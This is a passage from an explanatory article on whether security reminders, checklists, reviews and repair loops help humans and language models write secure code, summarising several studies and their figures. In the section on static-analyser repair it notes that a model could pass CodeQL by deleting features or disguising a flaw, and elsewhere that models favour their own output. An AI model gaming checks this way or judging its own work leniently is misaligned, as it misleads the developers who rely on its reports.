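*SecReason* used a language model to write rules based on insecure answers to the same tasks that were in the test. These rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. Rules derived from only half of the tasks caught 97% of the flaws in that half and 7% in the other half. The results of 73% to 98% therefore show how well warnings could work if someone always knew which flaw to expect. The prompt that described the right flaw had the same advantage, because the description came from the benchmark's answer key.

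When the warning system used a public set of rules, only 28% of Qwen's programs and 23% of Gemma's were secure and working. In most of the insecure runs, no warning appeared. On these tasks, a general request did twice as well as the warning system with those rules and required no knowledge of the flaw, though a developer could use both.

Whoever writes a warning for human programmers also has to anticipate the mistake. In the vacation-form experiment, most reviewers missed the negative-number flaw even after they knew the code contained a vulnerability. A capable model may be able to name the vulnerability on its own, as GPT-4o did for 71% of the SecCodePLT tasks, but help is most needed on the remaining tasks.

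### Secure programs that stop working

Help with security can also break a program. In the table above, the share of programs that didn't work rose from 5% to 15% with a general request and to 19% with a description of the flaw. Across all of CWEval, however, a request made almost no difference to whether Xu and colleagues' models could produce working code, although the models had ten attempts at each task.

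Larger programs give a mixed picture. Xu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B build complete web applications from BaxBench, with one attempt at each:

| Prompt | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| General request | 64.6% | 37.3% |
| List of likely flaws | 62.0% | 42.2% |

Both kinds of help were worthwhile overall, but in JavaScript the general request raised the share of applications that passed the security tests from 40.2% to 44.6% and lowered the share that worked from 59.8% to 54.5%. The share that did both stayed at 34.8%, so the user gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues kept their security prompts short partly because they worried that more elaborate ones would make their agents' code less likely to work.

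Some of the Bonn students never reached the security part because they were stuck on technical problems. A model instead attempts the whole task in one go, but the defence it adds may reject legitimate input or stop the program from compiling. We can't tell from the human planning experiment whether planning causes similar problems in people's code, because participants were allowed to write pseudocode, which can't be run.

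Some of the models' loss should be avoidable. Of the 110 broken programs that the warning system produced, 58 called library functions that the installed version didn't have, or called functions in the wrong form. The models couldn't compile their code. A coding agent that builds the program before handing it over would see these errors, as a human developer would.

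## Do checklists and reviews work for both?

Unlike a programmer with a reminder or a plan, a reviewer can read the finished program, perhaps checking it against a list of known mistakes. Most software companies have a second programmer review code changes, who may catch what the author missed.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

In the vacation-form experiment, people who had missed a flaw got both a warning and a second look at the code, so nobody could tell which had helped. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by having each person do a single review. They randomly assigned 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to four groups with different instructions.

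Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new users of a website and contain two flaws. When a database query fails, the program writes the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and plain-text password. It also hashes passwords with MD5.

One group simply reviewed the code. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability, but got no hint about what to look for. The other two groups got the same instructions and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, adapted from the 78 items in OWASP's code review guide. The shorter one had seven, all relevant to this code. Both included questions that pointed towards the two flaws, and the website warned reviewers about any question they hadn't answered.

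| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that people with the security request were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This is an odds ratio. Eight of the 33 people without the request found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 who received it:

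odds ratio = (84/33) / (8/25) ≈ 8

A few sentences of instructions tripled the share of people who found something, from 24% to 72%.

The request made the biggest difference to whether people found the password in the log file. Without it, only one person did, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff about this mistake. Most of the others said they had been concentrating on something other than security or had overlooked the line. Nobody needs special training to see that a log shouldn't contain passwords, so this is good evidence for the first view.

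MD5 fits the second view better. Among reviewers who missed it, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge, whether or not they had been asked about security. Asking whether the hash is strong can't help a reviewer who wrongly believes it is. One reviewer with a checklist hadn't known that MD5 was weak and wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice."

Reviewers got credit for a flaw only if they commented on the flaw itself, so they couldn't score well by calling everything vulnerable, as some models did in the yes-or-no tests. But the study reports only the flaws that reviewers found, and the request may also have led them to raise more false alarms.

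### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the request alone. The groups were small, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit. For the seven-question list and MD5, the study's estimate is compatible with anything from less than half to four times the odds of finding the flaw.

The checklist did help some reviewers. One had not noticed what went into the log until a question on the list prompted them to look again. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped, although ten said they could have found the flaws without it. A few admitted they had read the list only after finishing the review or had ignored it.

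Braz and colleagues also cite field evidence for checklists. Smarjov compared the use of OWASP's checklist during development with the vulnerabilities later reported through HackerOne, a website where hackers tell companies about flaws. Hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when the developers had not followed the checklist. Teams that fill in security checklists are probably more careful in other ways too, so the checklist probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

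Even if it could, the two results would not conflict. Filling in a security checklist also reminds people that security matters. The field study compares developers who had a checklist with developers who didn't, some of whom may have had no reminder. In the experiment, everyone compared had already received a reminder. A checklist could therefore be valuable in a company where nobody mentions security but add almost nothing in one where reviewers already look for security problems.

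Research on older, more formal code inspections is just as mixed. In one experiment, undergraduates with checklists found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other experiments found no significant difference.

### Checklists in a model's prompt

A checklist for a model would be the same set of security questions or rules in its prompt for every task. Testing it properly requires comparing it with a general request, as in the experiment with people. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) put a short security checklist in their prompts but didn't measure its effect separately. Their description suggests that the baseline runs used the checklist too. If so, it didn't achieve much, since only about 6% of the first programs by CodeLlama 7B, a small and old model, both compiled and passed a security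 scan.

Xu and colleagues' lists of likely flaws offer the closest comparison between a checklist and a general request, but a stronger model had tailored those lists to each task. A fixed checklist would probably do worse than a tailored list because many of its items don't apply to the task. Whether it would also do worse than a general request depends on how well the model ignores those items.

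Making a checklist longer doesn't seem to help. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* tested lists of one to ten flaws that each model had predicted in its own code. The share of vulnerable programs hardly changed with the length of the list, and lists of ten sometimes did slightly worse than shorter ones.

The wording of a checklist item can matter. In the same study, the researchers gave models the official name of the relevant flaw or an explanation of how it could arise in that particular task. On SecurityEval, a set of 121 tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the flaw in 12.4% of its programs both with no help and with the name, but in 9.1% with the explanation. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, the rates were 25.6%, 9.9% and 8.3%, so the name alone produced most of the improvement. On longer tasks taken from real projects, however, explanations were no better than names on average, and neither helped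 much.

MD5 posed a similar problem for the reviewers and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four reviewers who found MD5 said the checklist wasn't specific enough to help them. An item such as "MD5 is not safe for passwords" would have supplied the missing knowledge, but a checklist can't include a similar item for every outdated function.

### Detect, repair and retest

A model can also review a finished program and repair the flaws it finds. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested this on a web application for running courses that ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Most of the application's flaws were mistakes in access control. In some versions, a student could edit another student's post.

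In each round, the model reads the code and writes a report that describes a flaw, identifies the lines responsible and proposes a repair. It then uses the report to change the code. Two sets of tests run on the new version, one to check that the application still works and one to attack it. The repair succeeds only if the application passes both. Otherwise the model is given its earlier reports and changes and tries again, for up to four rounds.

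| What the model had to repair | Secure and working after one round | After up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw, already named (ChatGPT-5) | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One flaw, already named (GLM-5) | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One group of features (ChatGPT-5) | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The whole application (ChatGPT-5) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The models did very well when they knew which flaw to repair and had the relevant files in front of them. Larger repairs failed more often, usually because the model broke something. Among the six groups of features that ChatGPT-5 failed to repair in the first round, four no longer passed all the tests of their ordinary functions, and three could still be attacked. (One had both problems.)

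The PHP version of the whole application shows why a retest needs to cover both attacks and ordinary functions. From the second round on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the application also failed every test of its ordinary functions. The success with the Python version is also uncertain because its attack tests ended in errors, and an attack that crashes before it reaches the flaw doesn't show that the flaw is gone.

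These results are better evidence about repair than about detection. Across the 15 groups of features, ChatGPT-5 wrote 42 reports and Cheng had 42 attack tests, with equal numbers in every group. A reviewer who didn't already know the flaws would rarely match the number of tests every time, so the tests may have been based on flaws that a model had already reported. If so, any flaw the model missed would not appear in the results.

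### Help from a static analyser

A static analyser can do the detection instead. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, the researchers ran CodeQL on programs by eight older models and had each model repair its own code. In one version, the model received only CodeQL's message, which identifies the problem and the line but doesn't explain how to fix it. In a second, GPT-4o turned the message into an explanation with repair instructions. In a third, the model wrote this explanation itself.

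The table shows the share of programs with at least one flaw on SecurityEval.

| Model | Before repair | CodeQL's message | Explained by GPT-4o | Explained by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite | 42.1% | 28.9% | 20.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
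| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 51.4% |

GPT-4o removed most of the flaws without being given an explanation. The two Llama models fixed some of the flaws that the tasks were designed to provoke. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of programs with such a flaw fell from 24.0% to 19.0% with CodeQL's message and to 15.7% with GPT-4o's explanation. But the share with any flaw stayed the same because the repaired programs either already had other flaws or gained new ones, though the published rates don't show which.

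In the last column, the share of flawed programs rose when weak models had to work out the repair themselves. This could not have happened if the models had repaired only the programs that CodeQL flagged. Either they also rewrote clean programs, or this version of the test started from different programs. I would therefore be careful about concluding that such repairs make code worse.

One repair shows how a model can respond to a warning without removing the danger. The program unpacks an archive into the folder `/tmp/`, and an attacker can put a file called `../etc/passwd` in the archive. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file ends up outside `/tmp/`. After CodeQL's message, the model added this line:

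```python
member.name = os.path.normpath(member.name).lstrip("/")
```

The line tidies the file name and removes any slash at the start, but it leaves the two dots in place. After GPT-4o's explanation, the model checked that each file would stay inside the folder before unpacking it, which is the correct defence. The first repair resembles the unsalted MD5 that some freelancers added when the client asked for secure storage. Both are real attempts at security that follow the right general idea but get the details wrong.

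Long explanations can also help a weaker model less than short messages do. On tasks from real projects, where one program often had several flaws, GPT-4o's explanations were about 300 words long. StarCoder2, an older open model, reduced its share of flawed programs from 43.6% to 30.8% with CodeQL's short message, but only to 37.7% with GPT-4o's explanation. The researchers suspect that the model followed only some of the instructions.

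The study used CodeQL both to find the flaws and to check the repairs, and it didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked. A model could therefore pass by deleting a feature or by rewriting a line so that CodeQL no longer recognised the flaw. CodeQL also makes mistakes, and Xu and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on their test programs.

Sriram and colleagues at least checked that the code compiled. They had two small models write 5,000 short C programs, ran each through a compiler and CodeQL, and let the model try up to three repairs. The prompts for the repairs also included advice drawn from earlier attempts at similar tasks. The share of programs that compiled and had no CodeQL findings rose from 6% to 53% for CodeLlama 7B and from 23% to 63% for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B. (These figures follow from the published failure rates. The study also gives the share of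 DeepSeek's compiled programs that were clean at the start as 65%, but the same rates imply 40%.)

After all the repairs, 27.5% of CodeLlama's programs still didn't compile. The most common remaining finding was a failure to check whether `scanf`, a function that reads input, had succeeded. The system combined extra attempts, error messages and advice, then kept the best version, so any of these could have contributed to the improvement. Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system earlier with the same DeepSeek model. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, they reported that the model's rate of security flaws fell from 36% to 1.5%. In the larger test, it fell from 35% to 15%.

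### Can a model judge its own work?

A model that wrote a flaw because it couldn't recognise the danger will probably miss the flaw when it reviews its own code. If it could recognise the danger but nothing in the task prompted it to consider security, asking it to check the code for security flaws should help. In CoV-Eval, GPT-4 Turbo caught most but not all of its own flawed programs, which suggests that both cases occur.

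A different model may have different weaknesses. In Cheng's test, GLM-5 repaired ChatGPT's code as well as ChatGPT-5 did, but both knew which flaw to look for, so the test doesn't show whether a different model would notice more. Nearly all current models also share some weaknesses, such as writing code vulnerable to log injection, so a second model may overlook these too. Similarly, a second human reviewer doesn't help catch unsafe uses of MD5 if both reviewers believe it is safe.

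Models also tend to favour their own output over other work. A model with this bias might accept its own code too easily or reject a person's better repair.

This seems to contradict the earlier results in which models called almost every program vulnerable. The difference may come from what the models were asked to do. Asking a model for vulnerabilities encourages it to report some, even in good code, while a model comparing two pieces of work may choose the one that looks most like its own output. A model reviewing its own code could do both, listing many harmless issues and then judging the repair favourably.

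Models can judge work fairly well when they have a definite answer to compare it with. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, GPT-4o judged whether lists of likely flaws, written by itself and seven other models, included the right one. The two people who checked its decisions on this point agreed with all of them. Running an attack gives an even clearer answer because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the repair. But somebody still has to think of the attack, which takes the same knowledge that was missing from the original code.

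### People who work with a model's code

When a model writes the code, the programmer becomes its reviewer. Early studies disagreed about how this affects security. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Berens and colleagues, 2026), Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping list in C, and those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Both studies used versions of OpenAI's Codex, which are far weaker than current models.

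Jost and colleagues repeated the comparison with 159 developers hired through the freelancing website Upwork. One third used the free version of Google's Gemini, one third used the paid version, and the rest were told not to use AI. All the developers built part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. The instructions asked everyone to pay attention to security, so the experiment tests what AI adds when programmers have already been reminded.

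The researchers checked each working program for five flaws:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, developers avoided 1.81 of the five flaws without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

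The results behind these averages varied by flaw, however. Gemini seems to have helped with password storage and SQL injection, two famous problems with standard solutions. By a simple test, so large a difference in password storage would arise by chance about 1% of the time, although one such result is less surprising when five flaws are compared. With or without AI, nearly everyone left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. Working with Gemini didn't fill the developers' gaps because Gemini had similar ones.

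Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, unlike in several of the earlier studies, but the effect was small. About five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, according to the results table, though the text also gives 43%. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience. Their estimates don't really support this. Paid Gemini raised the odds by 54% compared with no AI, a larger increase than from five more years of experience, though the estimate for Gemini is less certain.

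Developers with security experience did no better than those without it. They avoided 1.95 flaws on average, against 2.20 for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Among developers with paid Gemini, the averages were 2.00 for those with experience and 2.68 for those without. Developers who knew less about security may have accepted more of Gemini's better suggestions. One of them said they didn't know enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure.

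The researchers saw only the finished programs, so they don't know which flaws Gemini introduced, which ones the developers removed, or what prompts they used. A study of how well people review a model's code would have to observe them reviewing it.

Bappy and colleagues did this with 14 of the engineers they had interviewed. The tasks were ordinary, such as writing the part of a website that updates a user's profile, and the instructions didn't mention security. Only two engineers caught a security problem. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were happy with code that had flaws.

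Of the two who succeeded, one read the code and immediately saw that the program took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different number. The other finished the task and then asked Gemini whether there were any other security concerns. Its answer included attacks that overload a website with traffic, which the engineer admitted to not having considered. The engineer's question was in effect a bare security request, and it worked, although nobody tested whether Gemini's new code stopped the attack.

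One engineer said that with AI tools, "security considerations take a backseat in my head". Another said the result satisfied him for the study but wouldn't have at work. The Bonn studies had the same problem, as students said they would have protected the passwords for a real company.

Reminders also appear to help developers who take advice from ChatGPT. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and others in which developers received manipulated ChatGPT answers, some of which recommended MD5. Developers often trusted the bad advice, but security prompts and guidelines reduced the amount of insecure code they used.

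### Twice as much code to review

Models can also increase the amount of code that people have to review. If a company's developers use AI to propose twice as many changes as before, people have twice as many changes to review, even if the share the company later reverses does not rise.

That would be reassuring about ordinary bugs but would say little about security. Companies usually reverse a change because something has visibly gone wrong, and a missing defence causes no trouble until somebody attacks the program. Even if the share of vulnerable changes stayed the same too, there would be twice as many of them:

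flaws released = changes × share with a flaw × share of flaws that reviewers miss

If the number of changes doubles, reviewers would have to halve the share of flaws they miss to keep the number of released flaws constant. In the experiment with 150 reviewers, a security request reduced the share who missed the password in the log from 97% to 54%, and the share who missed MD5 from 79% to 39%. If the request worked equally well in a real company, it would roughly cancel out the doubling.

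But reviewers would also need enough time. In the same experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and people who were interrupted for longer were less likely to. A company that doubles the number of changes without adding reviewers gives them half as much time for each change.
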